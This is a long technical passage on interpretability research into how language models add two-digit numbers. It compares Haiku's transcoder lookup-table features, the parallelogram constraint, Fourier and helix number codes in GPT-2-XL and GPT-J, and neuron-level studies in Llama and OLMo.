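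With a correlation of 0.72, the graph is a fairly good guide to which connections matter most. The comparison doesn't show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right, because both measures ignored the sign. The researchers don't name the model in their description of this test, and many of their other quantitative tests used the 18-layer research model, so the figure should not be quoted as a result for Haiku. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement in a related test on FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, using transcoders that each cover a single layer.

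In the test described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4.

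Over more layers, the direction of the effects in the substitute gradually diverged from that in the original model, but their size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect the fixed normalization denominators cause this, because the original model rescales its activity after a disturbance and the substitute cannot. This matters for addition because the ones-digit path has several steps, and a graph's predictions are least reliable for effects many layers away. The 98 and 91 do not depend on the substitute's accuracy over those layers, since Haiku itself computed what happened after the intervention layer.

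Haiku's transcoder is larger and less accurate than the 18-layer model's, and in the 18-layer model the largest transcoders were slightly less faithful than smaller ones. It is therefore not safe to assume a score of 0.8 for Haiku.

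## All 10,000 two-digit sums: what lookup-table features do and why they are needed

Suppressing parts of the circuit for 36+59 only tests one of the 10,000 sums. Operand plots cover all of them, and each plot completely describes how its feature behaves on these sums. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier drawn such plots for individual neurons and called the rules they found a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues drew them for transcoder features, then asked how those features connect to each other across all the sums.

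### Reading the shapes

The number of active squares on an operand plot shows how selective a feature is. The counts in this table are for ideal features that follow the stated condition exactly, but Haiku's features follow it less closely.

| Condition | Kind of feature | Shape on the grid | Active squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second number ends in 9 | Add | Ten parallel stripes | 1,000 |
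| Either number ends in 9 | Add | Stripes in both directions | 1,900 |
| First number ends in 6 and second in 9 | Lookup-table | Points ten squares apart | 100 |
| First number from 34 to 38 and second from 57 to 61 | Lookup-table | One small patch | 25 |
| Sum ends in 5 | Sum | Twenty thin diagonals | 1,000 |
| Sum from 88 to 97 | Sum | One thick diagonal band | 935 |

A feature whose pattern repeats every ten squares depends on a last digit, and one with a single patch or band depends on size. In Haiku, the patches and bands have blurred edges. Other spacings are possible. A feature for even sums would produce a checkerboard, and a feature for sums divisible by 25 would produce diagonals 25 squares apart.

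The plot of a feature's direct effect on the output can't replace the operand plot, because features that respond to different inputs can have similar output plots. The lookup-table feature _6 + _9 directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, and so would a sum feature for "ends in 5". But the lookup-table feature responds to a particular pair of digits, while the sum feature would respond to any pair whose sum ends in 5.

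### A taxonomy of addition features

Ameisen and colleagues sort the features by hand according to each feature's role in the computation and the kind of condition that activates it.

The case study lists five feature roles. Three are the add, lookup-table and sum features of the 36+59 circuit. The fourth is "mostly active" features, which are active at "=" on most of the 10,000 prompts and so can do little to distinguish one sum from another. The fifth is miscellaneous features, many of which look like hybrids of the other types.

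The conditions differ in precision. Some features pick out an exact last digit, some an exact range of, say, two or ten numbers, and others a fuzzy range. Some conditions concern a number's actual value, while others concern only its remainder after division (its value modulo the divisor). The most common divisors are 10, which leaves the last digit as the remainder, and 100, which leaves the last two digits. Ameisen and colleagues also found some features for remainders after dividing by 2, 5, 25 and 50. These rarer features could still help with the last digit, since an odd number divisible by 5 must end in 5.

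A few features respond to how a number is written, such as "starts with 51". One raises the scores of numbers that start with 95 and, more weakly, of numbers that end with it. Another raises the scores of "simple" numbers, meaning small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Features for written patterns have little influence on these sums, but Ameisen and colleagues suggest they may matter more in other tasks with numbers.

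A feature's role and its type of condition are largely independent. For example, "ends in 9" can be a condition on an operand, half of a lookup-table condition or a condition on the sum. A label such as ~36 + ~60 therefore gives both the role (lookup-table) and the type of condition (a fuzzy range of actual values).

### How a lookup-table feature got the wrong label

Ameisen and colleagues made numerous errors when they labelled features from text passages alone, such as mistaking a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

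If the passages had all been plain sums, the mistake would have been easy to catch. Ten ordered pairs of last digits have a sum ending in 5, and only two of them are 6+9 or 9+6. If all pairs were equally common, the chance that ten examples of a true "sum ends in 5" feature would all involve a 6 and a 9 is about one in ten million. But ordinary text often doesn't show both operands. In a journal citation, one of the numbers Haiku adds may not appear on the page, so a reader sees only that a number ending in 5 comes next.

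The researchers also had trouble telling apart low-precision features of different widths. Sometimes a feature seemed to respond to only a few inputs, and they could not tell whether it was that selective or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset. They could correct such errors for addition because they could run every sum. No one can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a refusal feature is harder to detect. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

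This mistake would also have changed the account of the circuit. The wrong label would have made _6 + _9 a second sum feature, and the diagram would have gone directly from properties of the two numbers to a property of their sum. Simple algebra shows that this can't work.

### The parallelogram constraint

Suppose that a transcoder feature's inputs carry information about each operand separately. Their total for the sum $a+b$ is then

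$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$$

where $u(a)$ is everything the first number contributes and $v(b)$ is everything the second contributes. Any constant can go into $u$. Now take two sums, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and swap their second numbers:

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = u(x) + v(y) + u(z) + v(w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

If the feature is active on both original sums, each term on the left exceeds the threshold, so together they exceed twice the threshold. The two terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

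Their example is a feature for "the sum is 5". It should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, but then it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. Here is one attempt to build such a feature, with invented numbers and a threshold of 3:

| Sum | From the first number | From the second number | Total | Active? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1+4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes, correctly |
| 2+3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes, correctly |
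| 1+3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes, wrongly |
| 2+4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No, correctly |

Adjusting the numbers doesn't help. As long as the first two totals stay at 4, the last two must add up to 8, but the feature can be inactive on both only if they add up to 6 or less.

On an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle. If two opposite corners are active, at least one of the other two must be active. Stripes satisfy this rule, and so does the regular grid of a feature for "first number ends in 6 and second ends in 9". A thin diagonal breaks the rule for any two of its squares, because the other two corners lie on either side of the diagonal.

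A general sum feature therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide in Haiku's transcoder. Each responds to a combination that a single threshold can detect. A later feature such as sum = _5 can then add up the outputs of several lookup-table features instead of working from the two operands separately.

The constraint also suggests that a precise last-digit path would need 100 lookup-table features, although Ameisen and colleagues do not make this calculation. Consider a one-step feature that depends only on last digits and is never active on a sum with the wrong ending. If it responded to two different pairs, such as 6 then 9 and 7 then 8, it would also have to respond to 6 then 8 or 7 then 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6 instead of 5. Each feature can therefore cover only one ordered pair, and the path needs one for each of the 100 entries in the one-digit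 addition table, or ten for each last digit of the answer.

### What the constraint leaves open

A single feature can detect some properties of a sum without an intermediate step. For example, it can detect "the sum is more than 90" if each operand contributes its own value and the threshold is 90. A single feature can't detect "the sum is from 88 to 97" this way, because it would have to be active on 0+92 and 92+0 without being active on 0+0 or 92+92.

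That range could still come from two threshold features without any lookup table. One would switch on at 88 and the other at 98, and a later feature could add the first and subtract the second strongly enough to cancel the first. The same method could in principle pick out sums that end in 5, though it would need many precise thresholds. Periodic codes for numbers could also provide the intermediate step, and one objection to transcoders is that they break up such number geometry into separate features. The algebra shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but the evidence that Haiku's transcoder uses lookup-table features comes from the operand plots.

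The proof also assumes that each operand makes the same contribution in all four sums. This is only approximately true in Haiku, because attention patterns and normalization denominators can change from one prompt to the next. Haiku can also start to combine the operands before it reaches "=", because the position of the second number can draw on information about the first. The constraint is strict only for the first feature that combines two otherwise separate contributions.

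### Testing it on 6+9 and 9+6

Lindsey and colleagues describe the lookup-table feature in the 36+59 circuit as responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 "(or vice versa)". Applying the parallelogram constraint to this description gives a prediction that neither paper states. If the feature combines the last digits in one step, then

$$h(6,9) + h(9,6) = h(6,6) + h(9,9)$$

A feature that is active for both orders must therefore also be active when both numbers end in 6 or when both end in 9. If this is right, the feature's published operand plot should show additional active squares at sums such as 16+26 or 19+29.

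If the feature were active on those squares, the label _6 + _9 would be too narrow. Both 6+9 and 9+6 end in 5, but 6+6 ends in 2 and 9+9 ends in 8, so the feature would sometimes support the wrong digit. Other features would have to outweigh it, since Haiku gets every sum in the range right.

If those squares are inactive, the feature must receive input from something that has already combined the operands. For example, one earlier feature might respond to 6 then 9 and another to 9 then 6, with both feeding into the feature that Lindsey and colleagues describe. Or a feature for two numbers ending in 9 might suppress the described feature on 9+9, and a similar one might suppress it on 6+6. The diagram is compatible with explanations like these because add features come before the lookup-table features, and some add features already respond to a condition on either operand.

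### Gated models can multiply

Ameisen and colleagues apply the constraint to Haiku's neurons as well as its transcoder features, because they describe both as applying a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. Many open models have a different kind of neuron. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, Llama and OLMo use a gated design called SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative called GeGLU. A SwiGLU neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream and computes

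$$\text{Swish}(x_{gate}) \cdot x_{in}$$

Swish is a smooth function with the same sign as its input. Each of the two weighted sums can have one term per operand, but their product includes terms that depend on both operands.

The contrast is clearest in small networks built for modular arithmetic. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) gives the formulas for these networks. In the standard network, a hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the codes for $a$ and $b$. In the bilinear network, it multiplies a value computed from $a$ by a value computed from $b$. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) treats bilinear layers as gated layers without the nonlinear function and describes their weights in terms of interactions between pairs of inputs.

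The parallelogram constraint therefore does not apply to gated neurons, although this is an inference from the formulas and these papers do not report it. A single gated neuron can detect "the sum is 5" if the residual stream represents the exact values of the two numbers. Let $s$ be the sum, and set $x_{gate} = s - 4$ and $x_{in} = 6 - s$. The product $x_{gate} x_{in}$ is positive when $s$ is 5, zero when $s$ is 4 or 6, and negative for every other whole number.

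A transcoder trained on Llama or Gemma would still be subject to the constraint if its features use the same threshold rule as Haiku's, regardless of how the model's own neurons work. Its attribution graphs could then show an intermediate step that the model does not need. Lookup-table features there would be weaker evidence about the model than they are for Haiku, unless direct tests on the model's neurons showed the same step.

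### How the features connect across all the sums

The diagram for 36+59 shows only the connections in use on that prompt. To see how the same features might work on other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at virtual weights, which are the same for every prompt. If feature $s$ writes $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ per unit of activity, and feature $t$ reads along the direction $e_t$ at a later layer, the virtual weight between them is

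$$V_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

The sum is the total of everything that $s$ writes before $t$ reads. The brackets denote an inner product, which measures how strongly that total points along $e_t$.

Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. In the 18-layer research model, for example, a feature that promotes the names of games has some of its strongest connections to features for calendar dates, peptides and car design.

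One remedy is to give more weight to pairs of features that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by an average taken over a large body of text:

$$V_{s \to t}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activity of $s$, with more weight on text where $t$ is strongly active. With this adjustment, the game feature's top connections include bingo, sudoku and billiards. But a connection with a tiny virtual weight can now rank highly just because its two features often occur together. TWERA also handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active alongside it.

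For addition, the researchers used the simpler remedy of restricting the analysis to a narrow domain. They kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the features' operand plots.

The connections around the 36+59 circuit look like parts of a general addition table. The feature sum = _5 receives input from _6 + _9 and from lookup-table features for 7 and 8 and for 4 and 1, so it can play the same role in 47+88 as in 36+59. The _6 + _9 feature also feeds sum features for several two-digit endings, including 15, 25 and 35. Ameisen and colleagues think each of these sum features probably becomes active when features for the right size also support it. In 66+59, for example, the last digits are again 6 and 9, but the larger size should favour 125.

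The add features are also reusable. The feature add _9 feeds lookup-table features that pair a 9 with other digits, such as 0, 1, 2 or another 9. On the magnitude path, ~36 + ~60 receives input from both add ~57, the feature active for 59, and add ~62. Overlapping add features can thus feed the same approximate entry, so the circuit does not need a separate entry for every exact number. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "Graph of Heuristics" because it adds connections to the earlier study's separate rules.

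These connections show that the transcoder's weights could support a general method. They are weaker evidence that Haiku uses this method on every sum, because the suppression tests on plain addition in Haiku covered only 36+59. Virtual weights also leave out connections that run through attention heads. The analysis therefore covers the steps from lookup-table features to sum features, which take place at "=", but not how information moves from the operands to "=".

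The cutoff of 10 prompts would also remove a feature that had memorized only 36+59, since it would be active on one square, or on two if it also covered 59+36. The analysis of virtual weights therefore can't rule out that Haiku has memorized some individual sums. The graph for 36+59 was not subject to this cutoff, so it provides separate evidence about that one sum.

### The same families in a smaller model

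Ameisen and colleagues also published an interactive map of virtual weights for the 18-layer model, with 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition. A precise table of last digits needs only 100 lookup-table features, so most of the 2,931 must have other roles, overlap or duplicate one another. This count is for the smaller model's transcoder and does not show how many addition features Haiku has.

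The smaller model has addition features that resemble Haiku's but are less precise. It was only pretrained to predict text, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, so this kind of addition circuit can develop from pretraining alone.

The similarity between the two models partly results from the method. The researchers used the same kind of transcoder for both, and the parallelogram constraint forces any such transcoder to include an intermediate step between separate operands and a general sum feature. But the constraint does not require features to specialize in last digits or approximate size, so finding both kinds in both models is better evidence that the models add similarly.

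## Addition in open models: lookup tables or periodic number codes

The lookup-table features in Haiku's circuit come from a transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained to use as few features at a time as possible. Haiku itself may combine last digits entry by entry, or it may use a smoother procedure that a sparse tool can only represent as a list of cases. Outside researchers can't check, because Haiku's weights aren't public. But they have studied addition in several models with public weights, mostly without transcoders, and two of these studies describe waves and circles rather than the lookup table in the Anthropic papers.

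### Short and long waves in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much each layer adds to the score of every possible answer. Some layers raised the scores of numbers near the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that share its remainder when divided by a number such as 2. For 15+93, which is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Plotted along the number line, the contributions of this second group rise and fall like a wave. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into sine and cosine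 waves, showed that the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The team calls the directions in the model's activity that carry such waves Fourier features, which are different from transcoder features.

Short waves can pick out a last digit because their peaks rarely coincide. Suppose three waves, with periods 10, 5 and 2, all have a peak of height 1 at 95. Their heights at other numbers depend only on the last digit:

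| Last digit | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 0.12 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −2.12 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Added together, the three waves act as a "sum ends in 5" feature. Their total is the same for 85, 95 and 105, so distinguishing these numbers requires a component with a longer period.

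To test whether GPT-2-XL depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs and measured accuracy again. They counted a wave as short if its period was about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention layers only | From MLP layers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

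GPT-2-XL's errors resemble those Haiku made when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of its circuit. Without long waves in its MLP layers, GPT-2-XL still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. It missed by less than 6 when the short waves were removed from its attention layers. So GPT-2-XL, studied with a different method, also handles the last digit and the size of a sum separately.

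The table fits Haiku's diagram less well on the last digit, which GPT-2-XL gets mainly through its attention layers. In the diagram, MLP features look up the last digit and attention heads only deliver the operands. The difference may come from the prompt. In "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" several tokens follow the second number, so an MLP layer could work out the last digit at one of them and an attention head could then copy it to the end. The difference could also come from the attribution graph, which freezes attention patterns and would miss a calculation that depended on changing them.

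The short waves come from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no short waves and reached only 94.44% accuracy. It was often off by one, as a model with only a size estimate tends to be. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from scratch, but 100% in all five attempts when it started with the pretrained model's number embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings already contain waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

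Zhou and colleagues also found the kind of mistake predicted earlier for the 18-layer model. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten in 93% of cases for GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the models estimate the size of the sum, because a model that added digit by digit and dropped a carry would also be off by ten.

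### The number helix and the Clock

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), doubted that models do arithmetic by a single procedure. In their account, each neuron in a sparse set responds to a simple pattern in the operands or the result, and together these rules of thumb produce the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models add using a specific algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Most of their detailed work is on GPT-J, because its neurons are simpler to interpret than Llama's gated ones.

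They began with how GPT-J stores a single number. After the first layer, the activity for the numbers 0 to 360 had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the activity for 0 to 99 also had a component that grew roughly in a straight line. They combined these into one formula:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\mathsf T}$$

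The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ maps the result into the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number a position on a circle. With a single circle and the straight-line term, the numbers would wind upwards like the thread of a screw, hence the name. The four circles and the straight-line term together describe each number with nine values.

A good fit doesn't show that GPT-J uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with several other replacements:

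| What replaced the activity | Rise in the right answer's score |
| --- | --- |
| The model's real activity for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles only, without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

Each figure is for the best layer. The helix recovers about 86% of the real activity's effect, more than a general-purpose summary of the activity does (the fourth row). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is unlikely to be just flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activity at that number.

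The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers. The general-purpose summary did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so those tasks probably use something the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that the model adds using the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had earlier found in small networks trained on modular addition. On a circle of period 10, each unit is worth 36°, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The number 36 ends in 6, so it sits at 6 × 36°, or 216°. The number 59 ends in 9, so it sits at 9 × 36°, or 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The full turn doesn't change the position, so finding the ones digit doesn't require a step to carry the 1.

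The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | One unit | 36 | 59 | Sum, less full turns | What it says about 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

The circle of period 100 would be enough for the last two digits if the arithmetic were exact, but the small errors in a network's values make it much less reliable. An error of 15° on that circle shifts the answer by about four numbers. The same error on the circle of period 10 leaves the last digit unchanged, because neighbouring digits are 36° apart. The long circle is therefore better suited to estimating the answer's rough size and the short ones to finding its exact last digit. Haiku's circuit splits the task in the same way.

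Kantamneni and Tegmark also worked out where each step happens in GPT-J. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that into scores for the possible answers. 17 of the model's 448 heads account for 80% of the heads' total contribution.

### Storing numbers is one question and combining them is another

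The helix is a claim about how a model stores numbers. The Clock and Haiku's lookup table are both claims about how a model combines them, so the lookup table is compatible with the helix but conflicts with the Clock.

The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum describes GPT-J's activity at the last token very well, in some layers better than a summary with three times as many dimensions. They also found a sum helix in the other two models, and take this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock. But a sum helix at the last token only shows what the model has computed, because a table of 100 entries, with each answer written as a point on a circle, would produce the same helix.

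Rotation is also harder for a network than it looks on paper. To find the position of a sum on a circle, the model needs

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar formula for the sine. Both contain products of something from the first number and something from the second. A neuron in GPT-J applies a nonlinear function to a single weighted sum, so it can't multiply two values by itself. Many neurons have to approximate the products together.

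One way to do this looks a lot like a lookup table. Imagine a unit that reads the two circles of period 10 and adds up how close the first number is to the position of 6 and how close the second is to the position of 9:

$$\cos\big(36^\circ(a-6)\big) + \cos\big(36^\circ(b-9)\big)$$

For 36+59 the total is 2. The next-best combinations, such as a 6 with an 8 or a 5 with a 9, give 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit is active only for a 6 and a 9, so it is an entry in a lookup table. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active for nine neighbouring pairs of digits, so it no longer identifies a single pair. A network made of such units would store its operands and sums on circles and still add by lookup.

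Kantamneni and Tegmark report that helices also describe the inputs of individual neurons. A helix would describe the hypothetical unit's input too, because that input is a sum of two waves.

Silencing parts of the model would be a better way to tell the two accounts apart. If a model has a separate entry for 6 and 9, silencing it should disrupt 36+59 and 16+29 but not 37+58, even though all three sums end in 5. If a model uses rotation, the same parts handle every pair of digits, so silencing them should disrupt other pairs too. Ameisen and colleagues reversed `_6 + _9` in Haiku only on 36+59, so their result doesn't show which of these would happen.

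### What a transcoder does to a circle

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a review of circuit research with contributors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. They raise the helix as an objection to attribution graphs. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so transcoders can "shatter" a shape such as a circle into unrelated pieces. They give Haiku-style lookup-table features as their example. Lindsey and Ameisen also led the two Haiku papers, so they are partly criticizing their own method.

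The last digit shows how this might happen. A transcoder could describe the circle of period 10 with four features, for up, down, left and right. A number ending in 0 or 5 lies on an axis and needs only one feature, while any other number needs two, for an average of 1.8 active features. The transcoder could also use ten features, one for each digit, with exactly one active at a time. Training penalises active features but not the total number of features, so it favours the set of ten. These ten features reproduce the circle perfectly, but their labels don't show that 6 is next to 7 and opposite 1.

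The circle might still be recoverable. Each of the ten features has to write its own point on the circle to the residual stream, so the directions they write in should form a circle. One could check this for the features that respond to a sum's last digit, though only Anthropic can do so for Haiku.

The review also objects that an attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it is an "execution trace" rather than an algorithm. A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but not directly how it computes x+y. This objection applies more to the diagram for 36+59 than to the rest of the case study, because the operand plots cover all 10,000 sums and the virtual weights are the same for every prompt. The plots and weights address much of this objection but not the one about geometry, since both describe transcoder features.

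A different task gives more direct evidence that transcoders make features look narrow. Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Researchers at Goodfire later traced the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder. According to the review, they found features that helped with the task, but some applied only to a small range of years. One was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11. The earlier study had described the same model somewhat differently, and the review describes the narrowness as a likely result of sparse training.

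The same doubt applies to rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to combine a dedicated rhyme feature with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The review leaves open whether models really combine several imperfect clues or the transcoder has split one clue into several. The lookup-table features for rough size, such as `~36 + ~60` and `~40 + ~50`, could also have either origin.

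Circles can't replace the whole feature list, though. One of Haiku's features raises the scores of numbers that start with 95, including 95 and 950 to 959. Those numbers don't repeat with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A Fourier transform could still describe the feature's scores, as it can any list of scores, but it would need many waves, and the description would be longer than the label. Features like this suggest that Haiku also stores some facts about how numbers are written, which the helix wasn't meant to capture.

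Comparing these papers can't easily settle the disagreement because they cover different models, and none of the helix tests used Haiku. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to one model, as a study of 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B does at a single layer. Another option is to check without a transcoder whether the model's own neurons fall into the same types.

### The same search among Llama's neurons

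Arora and colleagues took this second approach in an appendix to their study of neuron circuits. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums and traced which neurons contributed to each answer. This method involves no sparse training, so any narrowness they found would be a property of Llama itself.

They looked for particular properties of the sum, beginning with the last digit. They scored each neuron by how well its contribution separates sums ending in, say, 5 from all other sums. The score is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a randomly chosen sum ending in 5 than on a randomly chosen sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 means the neuron is useless for telling them apart, 1 means it always contributes more when the sum ends in 5, and 0 means it always contributes less.

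For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.93. The best neurons for 5 and 1 scored 0.995 and 0.999, respectively. Their plots show clean diagonals like those of Haiku's `sum = _5` feature. Sum features for the last digit are therefore not an artifact of the transcoder, at least in Llama.

As a check, the researchers repeated the search for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. If the method were prone to false alarms, it should have found neurons for these too. It found one neuron for odd and even sums and one, in the last layer, that lowers the output when the sum isn't divisible by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The method succeeded at 2, 5 and 10, which are also the periods of the waves in the earlier studies. Both accounts of what the model represents predict these numbers, since 2 and 5 are the factors of 10, so the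 experiment supports both.

The results for the tens digit were less clear. Many neurons scored well, but their plots were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be estimating the sum's overall size instead of computing a tens digit. In Haiku's diagram, the tens digit also comes from a size estimate.

The experiment leaves the lookup table untested, because every property on the list was a property of the sum. A search of this kind would also miss a lookup-table neuron. Suppose Llama had a perfect one for 6 and 9, in either order. It would be active on 200 of the 1,000 sums that end in 5 and on none of the other 9,000. If ties count as half, its score for "ends in 5" would be

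$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

which is below the 0.8 that the researchers required before they listed a neuron. Their result is therefore no evidence against such neurons. Rerunning the search with labels such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" would be a small change, and it would bear directly on whether the table belongs to the model. Even a negative answer would need care, because a model can spread an entry over several neurons.

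### Swapping one digit of the answer

If models build an answer from parts, it should be possible to replace one part and keep the others. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested this on three-digit sums in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. They first looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron with similar activity in 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 may be responding to the units digits, 7 and 1.

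They then ran the model on one sum and replaced the activity of the neurons for a single digit position with their activity from another sum. For example, 123+456 is 579 and 123+562 is 685. If the last-digit neurons control only that digit, giving them their activity from the second sum should change the first answer from 579 to 575.

This worked about half the time in Llama 3 8B. Swapping the neurons for the last digit gave exactly the predicted mixture in 51% of the 200 pairs of sums, compared with 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. The rates were 44% to 54% in OLMo 2 7B and only 15% to 33.5% in Llama 3 70B. When the swap failed to change the model's top answer, it often still made the predicted answer more likely, and answers in which a different digit had changed gained much less probability.

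The successes are hard to explain if the models memorize whole sums. Each of these models has a single token for 575, which is not the answer to either problem, and a model that had only stored 579 and 685 would not be expected to produce it. However, these groups of neurons are very large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, so they are not like a few neatly separated parts.

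The tens-digit result seems to conflict with Haiku's circuit, which has no box for adding 3 and 5. Part of the conflict arises because Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries from their main experiments, so each digit of the answer depended on only two digits of the problem. Those problems didn't need the carry, which Haiku's size estimate replaces. However, they also ran a supplementary experiment with carries in Llama 3 8B and concluded that the mechanisms are the same. A code with period 100 could also be mistaken for a tens-digit circuit, because it gives the approximate position within a hundred regardless of the hundreds digit.

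The experiment also can't show whether the model uses a lookup table or a rotation. The researchers chose neurons because they respond to a column, and we would expect that response both from neurons that look up a pair of digits and from neurons that help rotate a circle.

### When a number is several tokens

All the models discussed so far have single tokens for numbers well above 9:

| Model | Whole numbers with a single token |
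| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 999 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0 to 520 |
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 |
| Gemma 2 | 0 to 9 |

Google's Gemma 2 models are the exception. They read 36 as a 3 and a 6, and they write 95 as a 9 followed by a 5. Gemma therefore doesn't need to learn that the token "36" ends in 6, because the 6 is a separate token. It also doesn't need to produce the whole answer at once. At the equals sign in 36+59, it has to produce only the 9. To do that, it has to account for the carry from the last digits, but it can leave the 5 until the next step.

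An attribution graph for the first token of Gemma's answer might therefore contain no `sum = _5` feature even if the model has one, because the feature would show up one token later. With larger numbers, predicting the first token may need very little arithmetic. Every sum from 100 to 199 starts with a 1, so a rough estimate is enough for 60+90.

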